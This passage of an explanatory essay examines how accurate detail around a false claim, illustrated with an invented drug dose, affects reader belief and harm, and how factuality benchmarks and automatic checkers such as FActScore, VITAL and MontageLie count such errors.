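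People usually ask the same chatbot many questions, so its earlier answers may affect how much they believe the next one. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people a ten-question quiz with a reward for correct answers. Each quiz taker chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid to be persuasive. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

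In a study where people took a quiz, they chose the wrong answer 46% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35% of the time when a person did. Some of them would have got the question wrong anyway, so these figures overstate how many people were persuaded. Claude's influence faded over the course of the quiz, unlike that of the human persuaders. Quiz takers may have noticed that Claude's advice was often bad, but the study did not test this by comparing it with a version that gave only good advice.

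Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 difficult questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of these questions with a model. On the first four, the model argued for the right answer either every time or never, and some experiments added a version that was right half the time. The researchers wanted to know whether participants would accept the model's fifth answer.

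In the third experiment, which had 420 participants, the model's fifth answer was always false. Participants had answered that question correctly themselves, with an average confidence of 95%. Half of them learned the correct answer after each question, and half received no feedback. Some participants saw only the model's answer instead of the conversations. The table gives the share who switched to the false answer.

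| How the model gave its answers | First four right | First four wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Bare statement, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Bare statement, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

A good record made the false answer far more convincing with feedback but had no detectable effect without it. The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance, and with about 50 people per group, the accurate model could still have had an advantage of up to roughly 10 points. In an earlier experiment without feedback, participants were less sure of their own answers. They accepted the fifth answer 90% of the time from the model with a perfect record and 89% from the one that had always been wrong.

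The explanation based on trust in the source would predict this. The researchers chose the first four questions so that each participant had confidently got two right and two wrong. Both the accurate and the inaccurate model therefore agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice. Without feedback, someone who judged the models by her own beliefs would give both the same score, because accuracy can't raise a reader's trust if she can't recognise it.

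In the earlier experiment without feedback, participants said afterwards that the inaccurate model had been wrong more often, rating it 4.0 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.0 for the accurate one. They still followed its advice.

Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly start out trusting a model and lose that trust when they see it make mistakes. In their fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and gave everyone feedback, people accepted the model's first answer 83% of the time when it disagreed with them. After four correct answers, the rate rose only to 90%, a difference that could be due to chance. But in the third experiment, feedback raised acceptance of the accurate model's false answer from 38% to 67%. A record of correct answers may matter more when people have to give up an answer they feel sure of.

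Across all the groups in the third experiment, 17% of people accepted the false answer when the model only stated it, compared with 42% when the model argued for it. This difference resembles belief uplift, because one group saw the false claim alone and the other saw it with model-written text around it. But the text consisted of arguments for the claim, in a conversation where people could raise objections and get replies. The comparison also doesn't separate accurate arguments from inaccurate ones.

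### The missing experiment

None of these studies holds one false claim fixed and varies only the accuracy of the model-written text around it. Jones and colleagues come closest, but they varied answers to other questions in earlier conversations. The model also wrote new text for each participant, and different participants discussed different questions.

The missing experiment could use the beldoprin answer. Every participant would read the same false sentence about the maximum dose, most of them among other statements. They would also see a picture of the packet, which would let them check details such as the colour and strength of the tablets, but not others, such as how the body clears the drug. A model would write all the versions, and the researchers would match them for length and tone.

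| What surrounds the false dose | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Baseline for belief uplift |
| Accurate details that match the packet | Whether details readers can confirm raise belief |
| False details that contradict the packet | Whether visible errors lower belief |
| Accurate details that readers can't check | Whether unverifiable detail persuades |
| False details that readers can't check | Whether accuracy matters when readers can't see it |

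If trust in the source explains the dressing-up effect, readers should believe the dose most when the details beside it match the packet and least when they contradict it. The last two versions, whose details readers can't check, should produce about the same level of belief. If that level is also above the baseline, specific details persuade people whether or not they are true, as the Milk Duds seemed to. If readers believe the dose more beside the accurate uncheckable details than beside the false ones, that would be harder to explain, and might mean that the false details sounded wrong even to people who couldn't check them.

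Participants should rate how believable the dose is and, separately, how reliable the chatbot is. Some should see the correct dose of 40 mg instead of the false one, to test whether the surrounding details make it more believable too. Others should see the details from one chatbot and the dose from another, which would repeat Szegőfi's two-speaker comparison with chatbots as the speakers.

The groups would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two groups, with the usual 5% significance threshold, a researcher needs about

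$$n \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people in each group. Szegőfi's effect was roughly 0.4 standard deviations, which would require about 100 people per group. An effect half as large would require about 400. Researchers would also need more than one invented medicine, and some questions on other subjects, to make sure that the result did not depend on the details of a single answer.

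## When greater belief becomes greater harm

A reader can believe a false claim without being harmed by it. If one tablet of beldoprin stops a patient's migraine, she won't get near the maximum dose, whatever she believes it to be. A pharmacist might stop another patient who plans to take eight tablets. The nineteen true statements increase the harm only if the extra belief they create leads to more or worse overdoses.

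### From belief to loss

The expected harm of an error is the average loss it causes per reader:

$$\text{expected harm} = P(B) \times P(A \mid B) \times P(U \mid A, B) \times L$$

Here $B$ means that the reader believes the false claim, $A$ that she acts on it, and $U$ that nobody discovers the error in time to prevent the loss. $L$ is the average loss when all three happen. Each probability depends on the earlier steps. For example, a patient who is sure of a dose is less likely to check it. The formula leaves out people who act on a claim they only half believe, as some of Szegőfi's bettors probably did.

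The figures in this table are invented. In the last column, the full answer also helps some patients notice the mistake.

| | Dose alone | Full answer | Full answer that helps expose the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who believe the dose | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Believers who take more than 40 mg | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Overdoses that nobody prevents in time | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Days of illness per overdose | 3 | 3 | 3 |
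| Days of illness per 100 patients | 15 | 21 | 12.6 |

If the surrounding detail changes only belief, harm rises in the same proportion as belief, here by 40%. But if the full answer also cuts the share of errors that nobody catches from 50% to below about 36%, it does less harm than an answer that gives only the dose.

Surrounding detail could affect every step. The patient can work out from the tablet strength that 80 mg means eight tablets, which makes the advice easier to follow but easier to question. The warning about kidney disease may reduce the average harm by protecting the people whom an overdose would hurt most.

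The same rise in belief also matters more for some readers than for others. Suppose a patient will take an eighth tablet only if she is at least 60% sure that it is safe. Raising her confidence from 50% to 70% would lead her to take it, but raising it from 20% to 40% would not. Most of the experiments on belief uplift don't measure whether people act on their beliefs. Szegőfi's betting experiment came closest, but its participants were risking pennies, and people may be more careful with their health.

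### Partly false stories about COVID-19

An error does less harm if a correction reaches the reader and works. Hameleers's *Covid-19 disinformation* describes an experiment which suggests that partly false stories are more credible than fabricated ones and harder to correct. In the experiment, 1,490 people in Germany each read accurate, partly false or fabricated versions of two news stories, one about migrants and one about runners.

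| Version | Story about migrants | Story about runners |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Refugees arrived in Mannheim by bus and kept their distance | There is no evidence that runners are as dangerous as people sometimes assume |
| Partly false | The refugees stood too close together | Two metres is not enough distance from runners and cyclists |
| Fabricated | The migrants held illegal parties | Runners are extremely dangerous and easily infect people they pass |

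Readers found the accurate stories most credible, the partly false ones less credible, and the fabricated ones least credible. This ranking would be expected if true material made a nearby falsehood more believable, but the false claims themselves also differed. Standing too close together is more ordinary than holding an illegal party, so readers might have found it more believable even without true material around it. The team acknowledges that the versions may also have differed in how negative they were and in the positions they took.

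Some participants then read a fact-check, which convinced many of them that the false stories were inaccurate. On a seven-point scale, it raised ratings of inaccuracy by an estimated 2.7 to 2.8 points for fabricated stories and 2.1 to 2.2 points for partly false ones, compared with accurate stories. The margins of error overlap, so the difference between the two effects is uncertain.

The fact-check also lowered agreement with related opinions by 0.7 to 0.8 points after a fabricated story, but had no detectable effect after a partly false one. One of these opinions was that Germany should stop receiving refugees during the pandemic. A reader could accept that the refugees in Mannheim had kept their distance and still hold that opinion. The partly false story may also have changed fewer opinions, which would leave less for the fact-check to undo.

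Hameleers concludes that subtle falsehoods are more dangerous than blatant ones. This is an inference from what people believed and how they responded to corrections, since the experiment did not measure what they did afterwards.

### What remains after a retraction

In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) tested what remains of a belief after people learn that its basis was irrelevant. They asked 1,500 people to guess what percentage of analysts had a positive view of each of four invented companies. Every percentage was equally likely, so the sensible starting guess was 50. Participants then saw one analyst's positive or negative verdict. For half of the companies, the verdict came with a short story, such as one praising the leadership's vision and discipline.

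For some companies, participants later learned that the analyst had been talking about a different company, so their guesses should have gone back to 50. Instead, their guesses remained 1.3 points from 50 in the direction of the verdict after a bare verdict, and 4.2 points after a verdict with a story. The story had a similar effect even when participants knew before reading it that it was irrelevant. People were also more confident in their guesses after false stories than after bare verdicts, even though those guesses were less accurate.

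A shift of four points out of 100 is small, and would change a decision only for somebody already close to making it. It is unclear whether neutral detail has this effect. In another experiment with 750 people, the team replaced the praise and criticism with plain facts about the company's offices, products and clients. These stories left people only 0.9 points further from 50 than bare verdicts did, a difference that could easily be chance (95% confidence interval: −0.7 to 2.4).

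Musolff and colleagues conclude that persuasive content causes the effect. They suggest that a glowing story brings successful companies to mind and that people can't fully undo this afterwards. When participants were recorded talking about a company, their tone of voice matched the retracted verdict more strongly if the verdict had come with a story.

The results for the neutral stories are inconclusive, however. Written stories with praise or criticism left people 2.4 points further from 50, which is at the upper end of the range for neutral ones. Based on the published figures, the two kinds of story differ by about 1.5 points, give or take 2. Neutral detail might have no lasting effect after a retraction, or it might have as much as praise does.

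That uncertainty matters for beldoprin because the details in that answer are neutral. The correction would also be different. Participants had to disregard the analyst's whole message, but a patient who learns that the maximum is 40 mg gets a replacement figure and can still believe the other nineteen statements. If the chatbot itself corrects the dose, the patient's trust in it from those statements might even make the correction more convincing.

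### How doctors grade a model's errors

Some errors do far more harm than others, and medical researchers have begun to grade them. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors checked 12,999 sentences in 450 notes that GPT-4, now an old model, had written from transcripts of medical consultations. The transcripts did not support 191 of the sentences, or 1.5%. The doctors classed 84 of these as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The notes averaged about 29 sentences, so an unsupported sentence typically appeared among more than two dozen others, nearly all of which the transcript supported.

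Major errors appeared most often in the treatment plan, the part of the note that colleagues and patients are most likely to act on. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product used some of the prompts they tested.

Some later studies of newer systems found little potential for serious harm. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes a ten-week trial in which a system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted summaries of patients' stays at a Stanford hospital unit. Physicians assessed 100 of the drafts and judged that 88 had no potential for harm, even though 20 contained inaccuracies and 25 left something out. They rated one draft as likely to cause moderate harm, but two investigators then decided it posed no risk. In *The anatomy of a personal health agent*, clinicians judged that 83% of a model's health summaries had little or no potential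 for harm, 15% could cause mild harm and 2% could cause moderate to severe harm.

*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* reports that a model's summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as "severe" when it was moderate. A physician who trusted that one word might have chosen the wrong treatment.

None of these studies measured harm to a patient. The doctors judged what an error could do, usually assuming that nobody would correct it. In the formula, they estimated $L$ and assumed the earlier steps would happen. A major error therefore gets the same grade no matter how easy it is to notice.

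### Errors that are hard to notice

Engineers have a method that does take this difference into account. In *failure mode and effects analysis*, a group of experts lists the ways in which a system can fail and rates each one for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* scores each from 1 to 10 and multiplies them:

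$$\text{risk priority number} = \text{severity} \times \text{occurrence} \times \text{detectability}$$

Despite the name, a high detectability score means that a fault is *hard* to detect. Suppose experts rate the wrong dose of beldoprin 8 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 9 for detectability, which multiply to 144. If the answer gave 800 mg instead, the severity might be 10, but few patients would believe that they could take eighty tablets a day. With a detectability score of 2 and the same occurrence score, the more extreme error would get only 40.

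Multiplying the scores can also rank a fault that could kill but almost never happens below a frequent nuisance. *fNIRS in global child health research*, which applied the method to a brain-imaging project in Bangladesh, therefore examined the most severe faults separately. Unlike the probabilities in the expected-harm formula, the scores can't properly be multiplied, because they are only rankings and a severity of 8 needn't be twice as bad as a severity of 4.

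In *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026) adapted this method to hospital discharge summaries written by a model. They listed 14 kinds of failure and replaced the usual scales with five-point ones. Reviewers applied the framework to 36 summaries based on the records of four patients in Geneva. After two rounds, they agreed well on how severe the errors were and how hard they would be to detect.

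Of the three ratings, detectability is the most likely to depend on surrounding detail, since an error may be harder to spot in an otherwise accurate summary. But even if reviewers who are looking for errors agree that one is easy to spot, a busy doctor might still miss it.

In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors catch errors in replies drafted by AI. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with a drafted reply, and four of the drafts contained errors, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. On average, the physicians failed to fix two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician fixed all four. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 35% to 45% of the physicians, depending on the draft, sent it unedited. Nine in ten called the drafts trustworthy.

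Doctors who read mostly sound drafts may have stopped looking for errors. But every doctor saw the same mix of sound and faulty drafts, so the experiment can't show whether they would have caught more errors if fewer of the drafts had been sound. It was also a simulation, so no patient received the faulty advice.

### What the true statements are good for

Accurate detail has benefits of its own. In a 2024 study that Mass General Brigham describes, GPT-4's draft replies to patients contained more detailed educational information than physicians' own replies, though 7% of the drafts would have been unsafe to send without editing. The beldoprin answer likewise tells the patient that alcohol worsens drowsiness, that children under 12 shouldn't take the drug and that people with kidney disease need less of it. If the chatbot gave only the dose, she would still have the wrong figure but none of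 these warnings.

The true statements may also help her find the error. According to the answer, each tablet contains 10 mg and the usual dose is one tablet, so a maximum of 80 mg would be eight times the usual dose. That might prompt her to ask a pharmacist, though it doesn't prove the figure wrong. Similarly, if a summary wrongly called a patient's aortic stenosis severe but included the valve measurements, a cardiologist could use them to catch the mistake.

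When an answer's only mistake is trivial, such as the year of approval, greater belief helps because the patient is more likely to follow the correct advice.

Leaving out detail can also cause harm. Asgari and colleagues found 286 major omissions in the 450 notes, more than three times the number of major unsupported statements. An unsupported statement was more likely to be major than an omission was, but omissions were far more common. A developer who shortened answers to make errors less convincing could therefore do more harm than good, especially if they cut the warnings or the tablet strength a patient needs to work out how many tablets make 80 mg.

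## How factuality and honesty tests find and count errors

Doctors can grade the errors in a few hundred clinical notes, but a developer comparing new models has many thousands of claims to check and usually uses another language model to check them. The usual test splits an answer into atomic claims, looks for evidence on each one, and reports the share that the evidence supports. An answer that gives the wrong dose of beldoprin alongside nineteen true statements therefore scores 95%, even when the test catches the error.

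### From an answer to a score

In 2023, Sewon Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which became a template for later tests. It uses a language model to split an answer into individual claims and check each one against a trusted source such as Wikipedia. The score is factual precision, the share of claims that the source supports, which is 0.95 for the beldoprin answer.

Precision alone favours short answers, because a chatbot that says only "Beldoprin is a painkiller" scores 1. In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues therefore included recall in their own method, SAFE. Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *FactReasoner*, give formulas equivalent to

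$$R_K(y) = \min\left(1,\ S(y)/K\right) \qquad F(y) = \frac{2}{1/Pr(y) + 1/R_K(y)}$$

where $S(y)$ is the number of supported claims, $Pr(y)$ is the factual precision, and $K$ is the number of supported claims that a complete answer should contain. The second formula combines precision and recall in one score, which is 0 if no claim is supported. According to Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, Wei's team set $K$ to the median number of claims that a group of models produced.

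Recall calculated this way counts true claims regardless of what they are about. Suppose that $K$ is 25 for questions about medicines. Three answers that all give the wrong dose would then score as follows:

| Answer | Precision | Recall | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong dose and 19 true statements | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Wrong dose and 39 true statements | 0.98 | 1 | 0.99 |

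The patient who asked about the dose gets the same wrong figure each time. If true statements make an error more believable, as the dressing-up experiments suggest, adding them raises the answer's score and also makes her more likely to believe the wrong figure.

Averages over many answers also don't show how the errors are distributed. Suppose two models each write 100 answers of 20 claims, and each answer has one reader. The first model gets every claim wrong in five answers and makes no mistakes in the rest, while the second makes exactly one mistake in every answer. Both have a precision of 0.95. Only five of the first model's readers see any errors, and seeing so many in one answer may put them on their guard. All 100 of the second model's readers see one false claim among nineteen true ones.

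Counting the answers that contain an error would distinguish these two models. OpenAI publishes such a count for major errors. Aigazine reports that 5.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's responses contained at least one major error, although only 0.8% of its claims were wrong. For GPT-5.1 Thinking, the figures were 8.8% and 1.5%. Counting responses gives a better idea of how many readers encounter a major error, but a one-line reply with an error counts the same as a long answer that is otherwise accurate.

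### What automatic checkers miss

These scores are only as accurate as the verdicts on individual claims. In *MAD-Fact*, Ning, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared three automatic checkers on five sets of claims already labelled true or false. The checkers were SAFE; FIRE, which searches for evidence only when the checking model is not confident; and the team's own system, also called MAD-Fact. In MAD-Fact, three copies of a model take different roles, such as critic and scientist, debate each claim and then vote. All three checkers ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

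| Set of claims | False claims SAFE caught | False claims FIRE caught | False claims MAD-Fact caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factcheck-Bench | 79% | 74% | 84% |
| FacToolQA | 79% | 59% | 75% |
| BingCheck | 69% | 67% | 76% |
| FELM-WK | 44% | 44% | 59% |
| FactEval-CN (Chinese) | 72% | 73% | 76% |

The checkers missed between 16% and 56% of the false claims. Between 26% and 45% of the claims they labelled false were true, depending on the checker and the set. With the larger GPT-4o, they missed between 10% and 46% of the false claims. Today's models would probably do better, but these figures show how much a factuality score can depend on the checker.

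False alarms become a bigger problem as answers become more accurate. BingCheck originally contained 3,581 true claims and only 42 false ones, so Ning and colleagues kept all the false claims and sampled 100 of the true ones. In that sample, 70% of the claims MAD-Fact labelled false were false. It caught 76% of the false claims and wrongly rejected 14% of the true ones. At the same rates, it would catch about 32 false claims in the full set and wrongly reject about 500 true ones, so only 6% of its "false" labels would be correct.

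A checker with these rates would reject two or three of the nineteen true statements in the beldoprin answer. Its reported precision would average about 0.82 if it caught the wrong dose and 0.87 if it missed it. A developer could not tell from either figure whether the patient had received a safe answer.

A claim may also lack support without being false. Jafari and colleagues had six models write biographies, and retrieved evidence supported at most 14.1% of any model's claims. The evidence neither supported nor contradicted most of the rest. Marinescu and colleagues used another set of biographies, written by ChatGPT, in which human annotators found support for about 62% of the claims. The models and people differed between the two sets, but a gap this large probably has more to do with the evidence than with the writing.

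Evidence can also conflict. FactReasoner, a checker built by Marinescu and colleagues, gives each claim a probability of being true based on all the passages it retrieves. In one of their examples, a claim that one passage supports and another contradicts has a 32% chance of being true. When a third passage contradicts the second, the chance rises to 59%. The calculation links claims to passages and passages to one another, but it doesn't directly link the claims in an answer, so it doesn't count the correct colour of the tablets as evidence for the dose.

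Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of 121 works on formal methods for fact-checking, that automatic systems generally return a label without recording which document decided the verdict or what would have changed it. A developer therefore can't tell from the labels alone which verdicts are wrong, much as a patient can't tell which of a model's confident statements are false.

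### Errors that resemble the truth

A checker might miss a false claim because the claim closely resembles the truth, or because the text around it is accurate. The wrong dose of beldoprin could be hard to catch for either reason, since it differs from the right dose by one digit and appears alongside nineteen true statements.

A false answer can escape detection just by resembling a correct one. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) studies detectors that are given only a question and its answer and don't look anything up. They turn each text into a point in a mathematical space where texts with similar words and subjects lie close together. If the question asks for the capital of Australia, the answers "Sydney" and "Canberra" land in almost the same place, since both names fit the question equally well. Marín predicts that these detectors can't separate such errors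 from correct answers, and experiments support the prediction, though there is no general proof.

Marín also had a person without specialist knowledge answer 212 questions from memory. Asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR works, this person described the repair of misfolded proteins. That answer was easier to detect because it used vocabulary from another part of biology. An answer that invented tax rules for a retirement account was harder to detect because it used the right financial terms. A false "80 mg" is likewise harder to detect than a false "eight bottles", with or without other statements nearby. Looking up the figure would expose the error even if the true statements around it remained, whereas removing those statements would not.

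There is less evidence on whether accurate surrounding text misleads checkers. *PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) tested small models that compare a summary with its source document. It used the F1 score, which is high only when a checker catches most errors and raises few false alarms. One checker, MiniCheck, scored 72.9 on summaries where a model had made one small change, such as swapping a name, and 33.3 on summaries with errors that models had made on their own.

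MiniCheck did better on summaries that were faithful except for one small change, which should be very hard to catch if accurate surroundings are the main obstacle. But the comparison is weak because the checkers had to judge unfinished sentences, the kinds of error differed, and Harary and colleagues describe balancing faithful and unfaithful examples only for the summaries with small changes. A balanced set makes a high F1 score easier to reach.

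A judge that reads whole answers might be more easily swayed by accurate detail around an error. In *Judge Like Human Examiners*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rank answers in ten kinds of task. They compared its rankings with separate scores for how much of a reference answer each response covered and how much it contradicted. The coverage score matched the rankings better in seven of the ten tasks. Yu and colleagues infer that these rankings depended more on covering the essentials than on isolated contradictions. A judge with that tendency could rank a thorough answer highly even if it gave the wrong drug dose. But the result could also have arisen because the answers differed more in coverage than in contradictions.

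None of these studies includes the direct test, which would resemble the dressing-up experiments but with a checker in place of the reader. An experimenter would show the checker "The maximum dose is 80 mg" alone, among true statements and among false ones, then repeat the test with the less plausible 800 mg. Comparing the two doses would measure the effect of resemblance, and comparing the surroundings would measure the effect of context.

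Splitting an answer into separate claims should protect a checker from the effect of context, because the checker judges a drug's dose without seeing the colour of the tablets or the year of approval. But many systems first have a model rewrite each claim so that it can stand alone, and that model sees the rest of the answer, so the protection may be incomplete.

### When one wrong word costs five points

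Even when a checker finds an important error, the final score can fail to reflect how important it is. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) built a test set called VITALERRORS to measure this in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*. They had GPT-4o write a one-paragraph answer to each of 6,733 questions from six existing collections. GPT-4o then made two versions of each answer with as few changes as possible, one that left out the most important piece of information and one that made it false.

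One question asks which tribe Geronimo led. The original answer calls him a prominent leader and medicine man of the Apache. The falsified version changes only that "Apache" to "Sioux", so a later phrase still places him in a band of the Chiricahua Apache. The answer to the question is wrong, but almost every other statement is still true. A careful reader might notice the contradiction, just as the patient in the beldoprin example might notice that 80 mg is eight times the usual dose.

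Wanner and colleagues compared FActScore with scores of their own, which they call VITAL. GPT-4o first labelled each claim as vital, okay or less important for answering the question, whether or not the claim was true. One VITAL score is then factual precision for the vital claims only:

$$\text{VITAL}_{\text{prec}} = \frac{\text{number of supported vital claims}}{\text{number of vital claims}}$$

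Another measure scores the whole answer 1 if any vital claim lacks support and 0 otherwise. The table separates questions with one right answer, such as the one about Geronimo, from open-ended requests, such as one for a biography.

| Score | Original answer | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| *One right answer* | | | |
| FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Precision of vital claims | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
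| Answers flagged | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |
| *Open-ended* | | | |
| FActScore | 83.6% | 83.6% | 78.8% |
| Precision of vital claims | 82.7% | 82.9% | 75.4% |
| Answers flagged | 52.7% | 45.5% | 73.8% |

Falsifying the key fact lowered FActScore by about 6 points for questions with one right answer and 5 points for open-ended ones. Answers to the questions with one right answer averaged 22 claims, so one false claim should lower the score by about 4.5 points. FActScore therefore detected the errors but gave the key fact roughly the same weight as any other claim.

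Wanner and colleagues also calculated a running score after each claim. Falsified answers scored around 60% near the start, where the altered fact usually appeared, and their scores rose as later true statements diluted the error.

For questions with one right answer, precision on the vital claims fell by 24 points, four times as much as FActScore did. If a checker labelled three claims about beldoprin as vital (the maximum dose, the usual dose and the lower dose for kidney disease), the answer with the wrong maximum dose would score 2/3, while the answer with the wrong year of approval would score 1.

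The flag appeared on nine in ten of the falsified answers to these questions, but also on 45% of the originals. Some of the flags on the originals may have been correct, because GPT-4o's answers could contain mistakes. Others may have marked true claims that the reference documents did not mention. A developer could compare two models by their flag rates, but a flag on a single answer isn't strong evidence that something important is wrong.

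The new scores helped much less with open-ended requests. GPT-4o labelled an average of 11 claims per answer as vital, compared with 4 for questions with one right answer. In a biography, for example, it is not obvious whether a person's birthplace matters more than their occupation. The vital claim is clear when a patient asks how many beldoprin tablets she can take, but if she asks for general information about the drug, the dose is one of many claims that a model might label vital.

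The precision scores barely changed when the key fact was missing, since an answer can't lose points for a claim it doesn't make. To detect omissions, Wanner and colleagues listed vital facts from reference documents and measured the share that each answer included. For questions with one right answer, this share fell from 52% to 27% when the key fact was removed. Omissions matter in medicine, where doctors found more major omissions than major unsupported statements in GPT-4's clinical notes.

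### Weights for important claims

VITAL precision ignores every claim that is not vital. Ning and colleagues instead keep all the claims and give each an *importance weight*. They ask several strong models the same question and count how many of them mention each fact. The more models mention a fact, the larger its weight. Weighted precision is then

$$Pr_w(y) = \frac{\text{total weight of the true claims}}{\text{total weight of all claims}}$$

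Suppose the maximum dose of beldoprin gets a weight of 5, five other claims get 3 each, and the remaining fourteen get 1 each, for a total of 34. The answer with the wrong dose then scores 29/34, or 0.85, while the answer with the wrong year of approval scores 33/34, or 0.97. Both answers have an ordinary precision of 0.95.

These weighted scores had a correlation of 0.70 with human judgments (p = 0.036). That p-value is consistent with nine data points, the same as the number of models the team evaluated. If each model was one data point, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9.

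Counting mentions can also give a false claim too little weight. If every reference model gives the maximum dose as 40 mg, the claim that it is 80 mg appears in none of their answers. Unless the method recognises this as a false version of an important claim, the worst error in the answer could get a small weight.

Yu and colleagues weight the points in a reference answer by importance, giving 3 to a critical point, 2 to a moderate one and 1 to a minor one. Their penalty for contradictions is the total weight of the points that a response contradicts, divided by the total weight of all points. Contradicting a critical point, such as a drug's maximum dose, therefore adds three times as much to the penalty as contradicting a minor one, such as its shelf life.

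Jafari and colleagues apply weights to recall. A model rates each reference fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question ($r$) and from 1 to 5 for how central it is to the topic ($s$). Its importance is

$$\text{imp} = \alpha \cdot \frac{r - 1}{4} + \beta \cdot \frac{s - 1}{4}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each rating counts. Weighted recall is the total importance of the facts the answer covers, divided by the total importance of all the reference facts. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5, a maximum dose with two ratings of 5 has an importance of 1. A year of approval rated 1 for relevance and 2 for centrality has an importance of 0.125, an eighth as much.

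This method does not weight precision, so the wrong dose still counts as one error in twenty. But recall also falls, because the answer omits the true maximum of 40 mg. The error that matters most to the patient therefore shows up mainly as a missing fact. Jafari and colleagues found that models covered highly important facts better than the full set of relevant facts.

None of these is a *context weight*, which would make an error count for more when its surroundings make it more believable. An importance weight depends on the claim and the question. The maximum dose of beldoprin is equally important whether it appears alone, among nineteen true statements or among nineteen absurd ones, though readers may well believe it to different degrees. A wrong year of approval could be very believable among accurate details and still deserve a small importance weight.

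The other statements do affect weighted precision, but they lower the cost of an error. If the false claim has weight $w$ and the true claims have a total weight of $W$, then

$$Pr_w(y) = 1 - \frac{w}{w + W}$$

As the chatbot adds true statements, $W$ grows and the score approaches 1. With the weights above, doubling the weight of the true claims from 29 to 58 raises the score of the answer with the wrong dose from 0.85 to 0.92. One unsupported vital claim sets the VITAL flag to 1 however many true statements surround it, so the flag doesn't reward padding, but it also doesn't count the error more heavily when the surrounding statements are true.

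Wanner and colleagues say that importance weights reflect how users react, because mistakes in vital information damage trust more than mistakes in peripheral details, but they did not test this with readers. In the courtroom experiment with the bank teller, contradictions about peripheral details lowered her credibility about as much as contradictions about central ones. Importance weights can still help estimate how much an error could matter if somebody believed it, but they don't measure whether anybody would believe it.

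### True statements in a misleading order

Splitting an answer into separate claims also discards the connections between them. Suppose a doctor's note says that a patient developed a rash and then stopped taking her tablets. If a model's summary says that she stopped taking the tablets and then developed a rash, it suggests that stopping them caused the rash. Both versions contain the same two true claims, "she developed a rash" and "she stopped taking the tablets".

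*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) tests whether automatic evaluators notice when a text misleads by changing the order of events. In one example, a man is violent towards his partner, Amy. They then break up, and she goes out with someone else. The misleading version puts the violence after she goes out with the other person, so that she seems to have provoked it.

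Their test set, MontageLie, has 1,303 source texts, which are television transcripts and passages from books, each with an accurate summary. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, and the team shuffled them. To control the difficulty, they counted the pairs of events that had changed places and divided by the number of possible pairs:

$$\text{shuffle degree} = \frac{\text{pairs of events in the wrong order}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

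where $n$ is the number of events. A summary with ten events has 45 pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events gives a shuffle degree of 1/45, or about 0.02. In the easiest lies, 80% to 90% of the pairs were in the wrong order, and in the hardest only 5% to 15%. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a smooth story from the shuffled events. When reviewers read 200 of these stories, they judged that at least 96% at each level of difficulty had changed the meaning and at least 98% had kept the events themselves intact.

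The team measured how well each evaluator separated accurate summaries from the lies. On their scale, 50 is no better than chance, and 100 means that the evaluator always scored accurate summaries higher than the lies.

| Evaluator | Easiest lies | Hardest lies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, reading the whole text | 68.8 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, reading the whole text | 65.8 | 59.2 | 63.5 |
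| AlignScore, one sentence at a time | 56.5 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| FActScore, one atomic claim at a time | 50.9 | 49.7 | 50.5 |

FActScore did no better than chance. The best evaluator scored about 14 points higher with the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so the difference comes from how the two methods use the model. Splitting a text into separate claims may stop accurate details from influencing the verdict on a false claim, but it also prevents the checker from detecting what true claims imply together. Checking the whole text at once helped only a little.

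The lies in MontageLie may be less subtle than their description suggests. The team told the model writing each story that every new event happened after the ones before it. In such a story, "then Amy went out" is a false statement about time, which a better splitter could extract and check. The team's own method, DoveScore, does something similar. It checks descriptions and events separately, then checks whether the events are in the right order. It outperformed the other text-splitting methods by more than 8%.

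Checking the order of events would miss some misleading sets of true statements. Everything the chatbot told the patient with kidney disease was true and in the right order, but it misled her by leaving out that the trials had excluded people like her. A recall test could catch this omission if its reference facts included the exclusion.

### Tests of honesty

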